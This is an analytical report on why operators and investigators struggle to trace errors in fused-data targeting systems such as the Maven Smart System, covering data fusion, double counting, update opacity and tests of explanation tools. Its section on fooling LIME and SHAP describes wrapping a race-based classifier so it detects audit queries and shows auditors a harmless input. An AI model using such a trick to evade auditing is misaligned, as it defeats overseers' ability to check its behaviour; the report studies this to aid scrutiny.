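# Opacity in fused-data targeting systems: can operators understand why an algorithm was wrong?

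## How a fused-data targeting system reaches a conclusion

A fused-data targeting system is software that combines several data sources to propose, rank or identify people, objects or places for action, while a human formally decides. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, and immigration authorities use related ones to identify people. The operator is the analyst, targeting officer, commander or enforcement agent who reads the output and acts on it or passes it on. The vendor is the company that supplies the platform or a model inside it.

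Military writers usually treat these systems as a type of decision support system. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines such systems as computerized tools that present relevant information or propose options to a person facing a complex decision. A route planner on a phone is one example. Under this definition, the tool often greatly influences the decision but never makes it.

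A fused-data targeting system is opaque to anyone who needs to know why it gave an output and cannot find out. How much that matters depends on who needs to know, how soon, and about which step.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System shows most of the steps. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined soon afterwards. The Smart System began as a prototype in 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide* (2024). "Maven" still covers other work, including the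 models that recognise targets. The Smart System is the platform where users see those models' results alongside other data. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it.

Use of the Maven Smart System has spread fast. Palantir spoke in May 2024 of going from hundreds of users to thousands. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that it had over 50,000, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported more than 100,000 by September. Most of these people presumably don't choose targets, since *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) describes uses in logistics, supply chains and budgeting. But the system became known for targeting. Stanley's testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike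 more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

Public knowledge of how the system works is patchy. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) drew on interviews and a visit to an army exercise, and deliberately left out the system's details because it was in operational use. CSIS used the Pentagon's public demonstrations and officials' speeches, but also unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, some of whose sources are anonymous.

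### From sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck parked beside a warehouse. The truck later appears third on a list of suggested targets, labelled as a missile carrier.

The system first collects data. Besides the video, there may be a radar image of the yard from the night before, an intercepted call, the position of a phone, and a map that marks the warehouse as a military depot. Manson reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and unnamed industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The figure of 179 covers the whole command, so it doesn't show how many sources bear on any one truck. MeriTalk lists satellite imagery, geolocation data and communications intercepts among the inputs, and Breaking Defense adds social media posts and readiness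 reports from friendly units. Each item should have a provenance, a record of where it came from, when, and what anyone has done to it.

Next, a detection model scans the video. Engineers train such a model on many labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. It then scores new images by how well they fit the patterns it has learned. Maven shows the result as a yellow box around the object on the user's screen. Nobody has written a rule for what a missile carrier looks like. The ICRC report contrasts this with older software, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a formula anyone can check. A detector can also get worse without any change to its code. At Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm's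 performance had dropped when the weather changed.

Entity resolution means deciding whether records in different databases refer to the same person, object or place. For example, it may involve deciding whether a truck is the one an informant reported on Tuesday, or whether a phone belongs to the driver or to someone asleep in the warehouse. Software typically compares attributes (a position, a time, a number plate, the spelling of a name) and joins the records that agree closely enough. If the threshold is too loose, the software merges two people into one, and if it is too strict, it splits one person's information between two files. CSIS does not describe how Maven does this. Breaking Defense describes only the preparation, in which Palantir and its partners spent years on the tedious work of removing errors from datasets and reformatting them so that previously incompatible systems could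 read them. That work matters for tracing errors because a correction to the input data can itself be wrong, and is hard to spot from the system's output.

Data fusion then combines the reports into one estimate of what something is, where it is or who someone is. In the invented case, the video alone might give a 60 per cent probability that the truck is a missile carrier, and the intercept might raise that to 85. Descriptions of Maven use the word "fuse" loosely. CSIS writes of a map-based interface that fuses all available sources, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a speech in which Stanley spoke of "a single visualization tool". Laying sources over one another on a map is different from computing one number from them. With layers, an analyst can look at the video and the intercept separately and notice a disagreement that a single number would hide. It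 is hard to tell from either description how much of Maven's fusion is of each kind.

At the scoring or ranking stage, Maven ranks both targets and ways of attacking them. According to Klare, commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Even a flawless ranking of these options is no evidence that a truck identified as a missile carrier is one.

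Maven now adds a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, to these functions. The model was initially Anthropic's Claude, which Klare says joined Maven in late 2024. The best-attributed account of its role comes from Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's imagery agency. He told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, identify patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. The evidence for other details is weaker. The names and functions of the individual tools come from unpublished Palantir documents, and the company's 2023 public demonstration showed an imagined scenario with features it was still planning.

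The same caution applies to the figures for speed. GZERO Media (2026) repeats Manson's figure that language models raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. CSIS cites a fivefold gain in speed and traces it to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so both figures probably come from the same claim. Neither account includes how many of the 5,000 targets were correct. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, after the company refused to drop restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace it. Whichever model is used, a generated summary adds a step between the operator and the original reports, and language models sometimes produce statements that no source supports.

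The operator sees all this through a display. Planners can choose which datasets to see, according to Breaking Defense, and Probasco notes that the system can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or clearance. Two people looking at the same truck at the same moment may therefore see different evidence.

Human approval comes last and involves more than one step. Analysts validate the labels that the models propose, and the chain of command later approves a request to strike. Between these, Probasco lists other steps, including locating the target and filtering the candidates down to lawful ones. The thought people give to these steps varies. Manson described an army artillery targeter who started out sceptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, reported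 second-hand, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

A system can also be designed to leave the operator very little to do at the approval step. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports a Palantir representative's example in which the platform sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. This is a vendor's description of what its product can do, and armies may use it differently. Still, it fits a concern in the ICRC report. When software merges steps that people used to take one at a time, the operator has only one judgment left to make, whether to rely on the whole chain.

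### Three questions about a wrong output

If the truck was carrying bread, the system has produced a false positive, meaning it wrongly flagged the truck as what it was looking for. Anyone who wants to know why must find out three things.

1. Which data did the system use?
2. What did the computation do with them?
3. Why did nobody catch the error?

If a warehouse stopped being a depot ten years ago and nobody updated the map, the system's answer will be wrong even if every later stage works as designed. Klare says the most likely cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 was a failure to update intelligence maps. An investigator with good provenance records can find this kind of fault without understanding neural networks.

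The data may also have been sound and the computation wrong. The detector may have classified a roof rack as a launch rail, or entity resolution may have linked the wrong phone to the driver. These two faults look alike from outside, but the wrong link is much easier to trace because it is recorded in the database, while the detector's mistake is spread over a very large number of small calculations.

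Even a complete account of the detector's calculations would not explain why the analyst accepted a wrong output, because that also depends on the analyst and the working conditions. The analyst may have had only a few seconds to decide, been cleared to see the video but not the intercept, or just seen forty correct boxes in a row. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and automation bias is the tendency that produces it.

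### Who cannot see what

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or its workings may not match the way humans reason. *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, a later philosophical article, quotes her observation that someone who receives a classification rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it came out as it did. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, applied the same three reasons to targeting in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), and he expects all three to affect military systems.

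Secrecy most affects outsiders, such as the bread seller's family, a journalist or a court, but it also affects insiders. An analyst may not have clearance for the source of an intercept, and the vendor may lack access too. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that customers have full operational control and decide whether the company's staff take part at all. If that is right, Palantir's engineers may never get to examine the data behind a wrong output. Knowledge of the software is also scattered, since at least 21 companies, and up to 70 by some interviewees' count, took part in building Maven at Scarlet Dragon. Someone with enough authority can, however, choose to lift the secrecy.

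Lack of technical skill is a much bigger problem for operators, commanders, judges and legislators than for engineers. Training helps, and the US Army plans to build Maven into its courses (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The training will help more if soldiers learn how a detector tends to fail in bad weather as well as how to work the interface.

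The mismatch with human reasoning affects everybody, including the people who built the model, and Sullivan thinks it is the most serious of the three. A prediction from a large neural network can involve millions of operations. Sullivan argues that even if someone wrote them all out, a person could not follow them as reasons. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* separates opacity of inference (how the finished network gets from an input to an output) from opacity of training (how the network came to be as it is), and neither kind can be removed by a security clearance or a course for operators.

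Roughly speaking, secrecy makes it harder to learn which data the system used, and the mismatch makes it harder to learn how it processed them. Lack of skill makes it less likely that anyone notices something is wrong.

### Before the strike and afterwards

An operator may have far less time than an investigator to ask the same questions about the same truck. The ICRC report cites estimates that searching for and analysing a target could shrink from hours to minutes, and some shorter processes from minutes to seconds. Army leaders told Probasco's team of a vision in which firing units choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people, the size in the exercises, divided the work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

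An operator can't investigate a neural network in 72 seconds, but can compare its output with an independent source or decline to act. The ICRC therefore asks for systems that let users cross-check an output against another source and give them time to deliberate. It notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is an established way to reduce civilian casualties. Planned operations can run over weeks or months, and in those, staffing and habit limit checking more than time does.

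The investigator has time to question witnesses, rerun the model and vary the inputs to see what changes. This work, called reconstruction, uses records and tests to establish how a wrong output arose and how people came to act on it. It requires the data as they stood on the day, the version of the model then running, and a record of what the operator had on screen. These can be hard to recover because Maven changes quickly. Developers at Scarlet Dragon worked in 90-day cycles, and Stanley told Congress that his teams had added new signals-intelligence sources and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Unless someone preserved the earlier state, the investigator will be testing a different system from the one that flagged the truck.

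Sullivan argues that nobody can check a black-box model's assessment of proportionality at the time, and that checking it later is "only marginally easier". But he is discussing a specific legal judgment, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage, which CSIS does not list among Maven's functions. An investigator with access to the records should be far better able than the operator was to check something simpler, such as the age of a map.

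### The case for using such systems

The strongest reason to use these systems is that there is too much data for analysts to review. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, so the alternative to a fallible detector was often no review at all.

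Analysts also lost time moving between separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Stanley described analysts turning between eight disconnected screens. At the conference Defense One covered, he said that commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now get them in minutes, with detections already marked. Both men have a stake in the programme, and Cukor's percentages sound more like an impression than a measurement. Probasco offers something closer to outside evidence. She found that with Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. But the 20 were working in exercises, and she credits them with efficiency, which doesn't establish whether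 they made fewer mistakes.

There is also a legal argument for these systems, since international humanitarian law requires commanders to base decisions on information from all available sources. The ICRC accepts that a tool that gathers more information, faster, may help commanders spare civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new focus on civilian protection too.

Defenders also point out that people make mistakes. Probasco calls the manual process inefficient and open to error from data collection to permission to fire. Holland Michel records the hope that software will make up for fatigue, stress, lapses of concentration and cognitive bias. All of this is plausible, but the flaws of the old method don't show that the new one is better. Stanley claimed that advanced AI can sift data "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but his written statement gave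 no error rates.

United Nations University's *Rational opacity* concedes that institutions run by people have always been opaque too, but argues that human judgments differ because people can question a flawed one, appeal against it and, if they persist, overturn it. That seems right, within limits. An analyst's account of her reasoning may be a tidy story she constructed afterwards, but someone can still question her about it, read her notes and ask what information she had. For software, the nearest equivalents are logs and tests. A platform that recorded every feed, model version and click could give an investigator more evidence than the printouts analysts once collected from terminals in different places. CSIS's long description of Maven does not mention such a record.

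## Theory: why a combined score is hard to trace back to its causes

When a single detector mistakes a bread truck for a missile carrier, an investigator has one image and one model to examine. Fusion makes the investigation harder because it combines many reports into one number, and very different sets of reports can produce the same number. This happens even when the fusion formula is simple enough to work through on paper, so some of these systems' opacity would remain even if neural networks were easy to interpret.

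### Three sources agree

The standard way to combine uncertain reports is Bayesian fusion. It starts from a prior, the probability that the truck is a missile carrier before any reports come in. Each report has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the report would be if the truck were a missile carrier than if it were not. The formula is simplest in odds, the chance in favour divided by the chance against:

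posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) works through a similar calculation, in which a probability of 75 per cent becomes odds of 3. In its example, two agreeing reports raise their shared assessment to 94 per cent.

Multiplying is correct only if the sources are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* explains that this means what one source reports must not be affected by what the others report.

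Suppose one truck in a hundred in the area is a missile carrier, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Three reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| What lies behind the three reports | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate observations | 1,000 to 99 | about 91% |
| Two observations, one of them reported twice | 100 to 99 | about 50% |
| One observation, reported three times | 10 to 99 | about 9% |

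The operator sees "three sources agree" in every case, and software that assumes independence gives 91 per cent in every case.

An explanation of the calculation wouldn't show whether the score was right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each report adds the same amount. A feature-attribution tool, which divides an output among its inputs, could correctly show three equal contributions, but its output would be the same whether the right answer was 91 per cent or 9 per cent.

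The likelihood ratios are another weak point. Intelligence officers often grade reports using the Admiralty code, a six-by-six scale of reliability and credibility. *Confidence Assertions* points out that the code has no numerical definitions, so anyone who wants software to combine the grades must choose the numbers. If each ratio in the example should have been 5 instead of 10, three independent reports would justify a probability of only 56 per cent. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) reviews attempts to replace the grades with probabilities, which researchers proposed because officers used the scale inconsistently.

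Maven may simply overlay some of its sources on a map, but an analyst who sees three symbols in the same place and feels three times as sure makes the same mistake without using a formula.

### Double counting

Engineers call the repeated use of one observation double counting, data incest or rumour propagation. Noack, Sijs and colleagues, in *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, describe how it arises in a sensor network. Sensor A sends its data to B and C. To save bandwidth, B and C each combine A's data with their own and forward only the result to D. The two messages D receives contain nothing to show that A's data are in both.

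Suppose, for example, that A, B and C each locate the truck with a typical error of 10 metres, and B and C each average their own reading with A's. If D treats the two averages as independent, it will report a typical error of 5 metres, when the actual figure is about 6.1. This is more accuracy than the data could support, because even the best possible combination of the three original readings would have a typical error of 5.8 metres.

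Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for an open-source tracking library, simulates the problem with two sensors and three moving targets. In one network, a sensor's data reach the final node both directly and through an intermediate node, while a second network lacks the extra route. The final node reports less uncertainty in the flawed network, and the tutorial warns that a naive observer might take this for better performance. The tutorial plots only the tracker's reported uncertainty and does not measure its errors, so the claim that the extra confidence is unjustified rests on theory.

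Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, prove that an administrator who knows who passed what to whom can sometimes subtract repeated data exactly. The estimate to be subtracted must also have reached the point where the subtraction happens. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives an example in which one early estimate reaches the last node by several paths, and the node can remove the repetition only if it also has a direct link to the origin. Similarly, an intelligence analyst with two summaries of the same intercept may be unable to remove the repetition if she has no clearance for the intercept itself.

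Designers can also prevent the problem by restricting the network, and Julier lists several ways to do this in *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*. For example, every node can broadcast every observation, but this takes a lot of bandwidth. The network can also be a tree, with only one path between any two nodes, but then there is no spare route if a link fails. Julier says that in a network with loops, no method that uses only local information can produce estimates that are optimal and have accurate uncertainties.

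How common the problem is depends on the source. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes a prototype for tasks such as identifying targets from a submarine. Early results suggested that dependence was not a serious concern for most sources, but intelligence reports might be an exception because the people who receive them often don't know what they are based on. The prototype ran on a 133-megahertz Pentium, so the work probably dates from the 1990s, but the point about intelligence reports doesn't depend on the hardware.

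Language models may introduce the same problem into the summaries operators read. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests whether combining evidence helps or hurts these models when the reports overlap. Its test reports are randomly altered copies of a shared source, so the exact answer can be calculated and compared with the model's.

### Combining reports of unknown dependence

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how far they depend on each other. Each estimate x comes with a covariance matrix C, which describes how large its errors tend to be in each direction. The inverse, C⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. Ordinary fusion adds the information from A and B in full. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

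C⁻¹ = ωC_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)C_B⁻¹

x = C[ωC_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)C_B⁻¹x_B]

The software usually chooses the ω that makes the result most precise. Because the weights add up to one, information that A and B share counts only once.

For example, a radar might place a truck to within 1 metre in distance but only 10 metres sideways, while a camera at the same spot does the opposite. Ordinary fusion would give an estimated error of about 1 metre in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 1.4 metres, slightly worse but still far better than either sensor alone. If the two sensors were equally precise in every direction, covariance intersection would not reduce the estimated error. Noack and colleagues note that the method never understates the error, however the inputs depend on each other, provided that neither input understated its own. It therefore doesn't protect against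 an overconfident detector.

Julier extends the method to other kinds of probability by taking a weighted geometric mean of the estimates. Combining each of the three reports about the truck with the 1 per cent prior, then weighting the results equally, gives about 9 per cent in all three rows of the table. That figure is right when one observation has been repeated three times, but much too low when three observers really did see a launcher. A commander looking for a missile battery may not accept such a low estimate. *Estimating and exploiting the degree of independent information in distributed data fusion* acknowledges that such methods can be very conservative, and presents preliminary work on estimating how much of the information is independent.

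Another option is to check for overconfidence while the system runs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends comparing a filter's errors statistically with its estimated uncertainty. If the errors are persistently larger than that uncertainty implies, the designers have probably overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise. This works well for a moving vehicle whose position the sensors measure every second. It helps much less with identifying a parked truck, since there may be no later measurement to compare with unless someone inspects the truck.

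### False links

All of this assumes that the reports concern the same truck or person. Suppose three informants independently and correctly say that a certain driver moves missiles, but a single wrong link in entity resolution attaches all three reports to another driver with the same name. The second man's score rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent, although nobody has said anything about him. A check for double counting would not catch the error, because the reports are accurate and independent.

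Even very accurate matching produces many false links when the datasets are large. Comparing a list of 1,000 wanted people with a register of a million involves a billion pairs. If the software wrongly joins only one pair in a million, it creates about 1,000 false links. Even if all 1,000 wanted people are in the register and the software finds every one, about half of its matches are wrong.

Sensor networks have the same difficulty. In Julier's examples, two nodes that each follow several targets must work out which of their tracks follow the same target before they can fuse anything. Later stages of the software usually treat a match as settled, and the operator may never see the score of a match that barely passed.

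### Lost uncertainty and lost dates

Thresholds discard information in a similar way. In Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's model of restaurant reviews, people form a detailed belief but pass on only a rating. A detector does much the same when it passes on only the label "missile carrier". Suppose a blurred image should have a likelihood ratio of 2 and a sharp one 50, but the fusion stage assigns 10 to every label it receives. With two other independent reports at 10 each, the operator sees 91 per cent in both cases, although the blurred image should lead to 67 per cent and the sharp one to 98.

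A threshold can also hide evidence against a target. If a second camera had a clear view and found no launcher, that result might have a likelihood ratio of one-tenth, which would lower the probability from 91 per cent to 50. A system that forwards only positive detections would not pass the result on, so the probability would stay at 91 per cent.

Dates matter for the same reason. If one depot in ten changes use each year, only about 35 per cent of entries from ten years ago are still right. Software can discount an old entry if it receives the date, but not if it receives only the word "depot". An outdated map entry may also have led to the strike on the school in Minab. Late data cause a subtler problem in tracking. Noack and colleagues explain that a measurement that arrives out of order breaks the independence assumption in the standard formulas.

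### Outputs that return as evidence

Feedback occurs when a system stores its own output and later treats it as new evidence. Suppose two good reports give a warehouse a 50 per cent probability of being a depot, and an analyst saves it as a "suspected depot". A month later the software treats that entry as a third source with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the probability rises to 91 per cent, although nobody has observed anything new.

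*State Estimation* (2026) describes a stronger form, in which two machines repeatedly send each other their estimates and treat each message as independent. If both start with a typical error of 10 metres, after six messages one of them will report an error of about 2.2 metres, although their two original readings can support an error no smaller than 7.1 metres. *Sensor Fusion* (2010), a set of lecture slides, traces such loops to untagged observations, which allow a sensor's own data to return to it and be treated as another sensor's.

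Mistakes can also feed back into a system through training. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes continuous updating, in which a model regularly trains on new data. If those data include targets that operators approved without checking, the model can learn its own mistakes, which would be much harder to undo than a wrong database entry.

### When an update changes the answer

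Hatherley's main subject is what he calls update opacity, which arises when experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. A system may label a truck a missile carrier on Monday and, after an update, label it a cargo truck on Thursday from the same image. The newer label isn't necessarily better. Even changing the order of the training examples can alter a model substantially, and if different sites update their copies of a model separately, the copies can come to produce different outputs for the same input.

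Better average performance doesn't solve this. Suppose an old model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and its replacement gets 950. The replacement may still fail on 45 of the images that the old one got right. Operators who had learned to trust the system on such images would now be wrong to do so, and they couldn't tell this from the improved total. Hatherley discusses a measure called the compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which would be 95 per cent in this example.

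He also considers explanations of the change itself, which would show why the system now classifies something as cargo when it previously classified it as a missile carrier. Like other explanations that a separate tool produces afterwards, these might only approximate what the models did. Another idea is a short "update card" after each change, but nobody could keep writing them if a system changed every other day, and operators might not have time to read them. This is a problem for a platform that changes as much as Maven.

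Hatherley argues that ordinary explanation tools can't reduce update opacity at all because they describe only the current model. That seems slightly too strong, since an investigator who still has the old version could run the same tool on both and compare the results. However, errors in either explanation would make the comparison unreliable.

Human experts change their minds too, but other people can question them about it, and Hatherley adds that their changes affect far fewer decisions.

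*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) applies the idea to changes in data pipelines, thresholds and interfaces as well as in the model itself. In a fused system, lowering the threshold for a detection from 0.5 to 0.4 can put a truck on the list without any retraining. An investigator with saved copies of every component could rerun the case, changing one component at a time, to find out which change put the truck there. If it was a new version of the detector, the investigator still wouldn't know why the two versions produced different results from the same image.

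### What provenance records would expose

A complete provenance record would make several of these errors much easier to find.

| Failure | What a complete record would show | What it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Two reports come from one observation | Two informants heard the same rumour |
| False link | Which details matched, and how closely | Whether both files concern the same person |
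| Threshold | The original score and the cut-off | Whether the original score deserved trust |
| Stale record | When someone last checked the entry | What has changed at the site since |
| Feedback | An entry began as the system's own output | What a model learned from that entry |
| Software update | Which versions ran, and what changed between them | Why a new network reads the same image differently |

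Records are better at revealing shared data than shared assumptions. Julier points out that nodes that have never exchanged anything can still produce correlated estimates, because they use the same model of how a target moves. By the same logic, two detectors from different companies may have learned from the same mislabelled pictures. They could then make the same mistake about different photographs of the truck, even though the photographs' provenance would look independent. An investigator would have to examine the training data or test both detectors on similar trucks.

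Keeping these records also takes resources. Noack and colleagues say that a central system can avoid double counting by labelling its data, but that tracking every dependence in a decentralised network often takes too much memory and processing. *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, calls such tracking cumbersome or even impossible. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) proposes an algorithm that tracks dependencies between estimates and bounds some of the correlations to limit how much data it has to keep. The algorithm is for position estimates from sensors, where engineers can describe the dependence mathematically. For an informant's report, someone has to ask where the informant heard it and write down the answer.

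A platform that gathers feeds in one place can probably label data more easily than a network of drones can. But many feeds will arrive already processed, so the platform can preserve only the history the sender supplies. Better records would also help prevent errors. A variant called split covariance intersection gives full weight to the parts of each estimate that designers know to be independent and treats only the rest with caution. With good enough records, the software would not have to choose between multiplying everything and reducing three real sightings to 9 per cent.

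An operator may be unable to use even a good record. Ferrario and Hatherley note that information about a change may not exist, may not be accessible in time, or may be too technical to use. They also warn that disclosing every change would overload people, and propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system. The same approach would suit the history of the evidence. An operator with 72 seconds can't read the full history of three reports, but could take in the line "three reports, one original observation".

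## Tests of explanation methods: do explanations describe what the model did?

An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. It can come from the system itself or from a tool applied to it. A faithful explanation describes what the computation did, but an unfaithful one can be just as convincing. If a display attributes the label "missile carrier" to a rail on a truck's roof, an analyst can see the rail in the picture and be satisfied, even if the detector responded to the muddy yard around the truck.

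Researchers rarely know why a large neural network produced a particular output, so they usually can't compare an explanation with the true reason. They test explanations indirectly by changing the model or its input, then checking whether the explanation changes too or whether the original explanation helped predict the new output.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

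E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel values, and S is the score for a label such as "missile carrier". The gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the software colours the pixels with the largest values. A variant called Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

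Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer until nothing it had learned remained. The gradient maps and those from GradCAM, which highlights larger regions, changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, although the network could no longer recognise anything. In the Integrated Gradients maps, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

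They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. An edge detector, which needs no training and no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same tests to object detectors, the kind of model that draws Maven's yellow boxes. But passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model, and a map that correctly highlights the truck's roof doesn't show whether the network mistook a roof rack for a launch rail.

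### Dividing a score among its inputs

Fused systems also use inputs that aren't pixels, such as reports, dates and phone records. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. Its best-known form is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula as:

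φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of inputs, and R is one order in which they could be added. S_R is the set of inputs added before input i in that order, and v is the model's expected output when only the inputs in the brackets are known. The method adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when input i is added, and averages that change over every possible order. SHAP, a widely used tool, estimates these values.

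In the example of the three agreeing reports about the truck, each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the prior is 1 per cent.

| Reports counted | Score | Gain from the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 9% | 8 points |
| 2 | 50% | 41 points |
| 3 | 91% | 41 points |

Each report comes first in two of the six possible orders, second in two and last in two, so its average gain is 30 points, a third of the total rise. This explanation is faithful because the software did treat the three reports alike. However, the shares would be the same if all three reports repeated a single observation.

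The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v when some inputs are missing. The interventional version fills the gaps with typical values and ignores any correlation with the known inputs. The observational version fills them with values that usually accompany the known inputs. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a linear model that used four inputs, including age and blood pressure, to predict deaths. Body mass index was not one of the four, so the interventional version gave it no credit. The observational version gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

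Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data", and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They changed loan applicants' details in the order of importance each version gave, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes that determined a simulated response to a drug. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. An investigator who wants to know what a targeting system computed needs the interventional version. The observational one might give weight to a man's home village even if the model never received it, though that could help to expose an indirect bias.

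Neither version shows whether three matching reports came from three witnesses or one. If the reports are always copies, then under the observational version, knowing one means knowing all three. Whichever is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the six possible orders again gives each a third. A causal version of the method may not help either. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that in a linear model, inputs with a common cause get the same shares as they would if the method ignored their correlation.

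### Manipulation, instability and impossibility results

LIME, another common tool, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP also relies on altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed that these copies often don't look like real data, so a dishonest vendor could write software that detects them.

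To show this, they built a classifier that rated criminal defendants as high-risk purely by race. They then wrapped it in a program that recognised altered copies and classified those by an irrelevant input. LIME ranked the irrelevant input as the most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 per cent. Against LIME, the trick also worked in 100 per cent of cases on a dataset about crime in American communities and 91 per cent on one about German loans. Against SHAP, the figures were 100 and 85 per cent. However, the classifiers wrapped to fool SHAP agreed with the originals on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases.

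The experiment shows that a vendor could use this trick, but it is not evidence that any vendor has. The trick can fool an auditor who can only query the model, though an investigator who can read the code has a good chance of finding the wrapper.

Attributions can also be unreliable when no one is trying to mislead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider the case where two inputs carry much the same information. Training can produce equally good models that rely on different inputs, depending only on the random numbers used at the start. A ranking of the inputs that is faithful to each model must then change from model to model. A ranking that stays the same must either rank the two inputs as tied or misdescribe one of the models.

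Their survey found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. This figure needs confirmation because it comes from a preprint by independent researchers, but the core argument is only a few lines long. Their remedy is to average the attributions over 25 or more retrained models, which helps in studying a dataset but is much less useful for finding out why the deployed model flagged a particular truck. Unstable rankings could well affect fused systems, where several sources often describe the same event.

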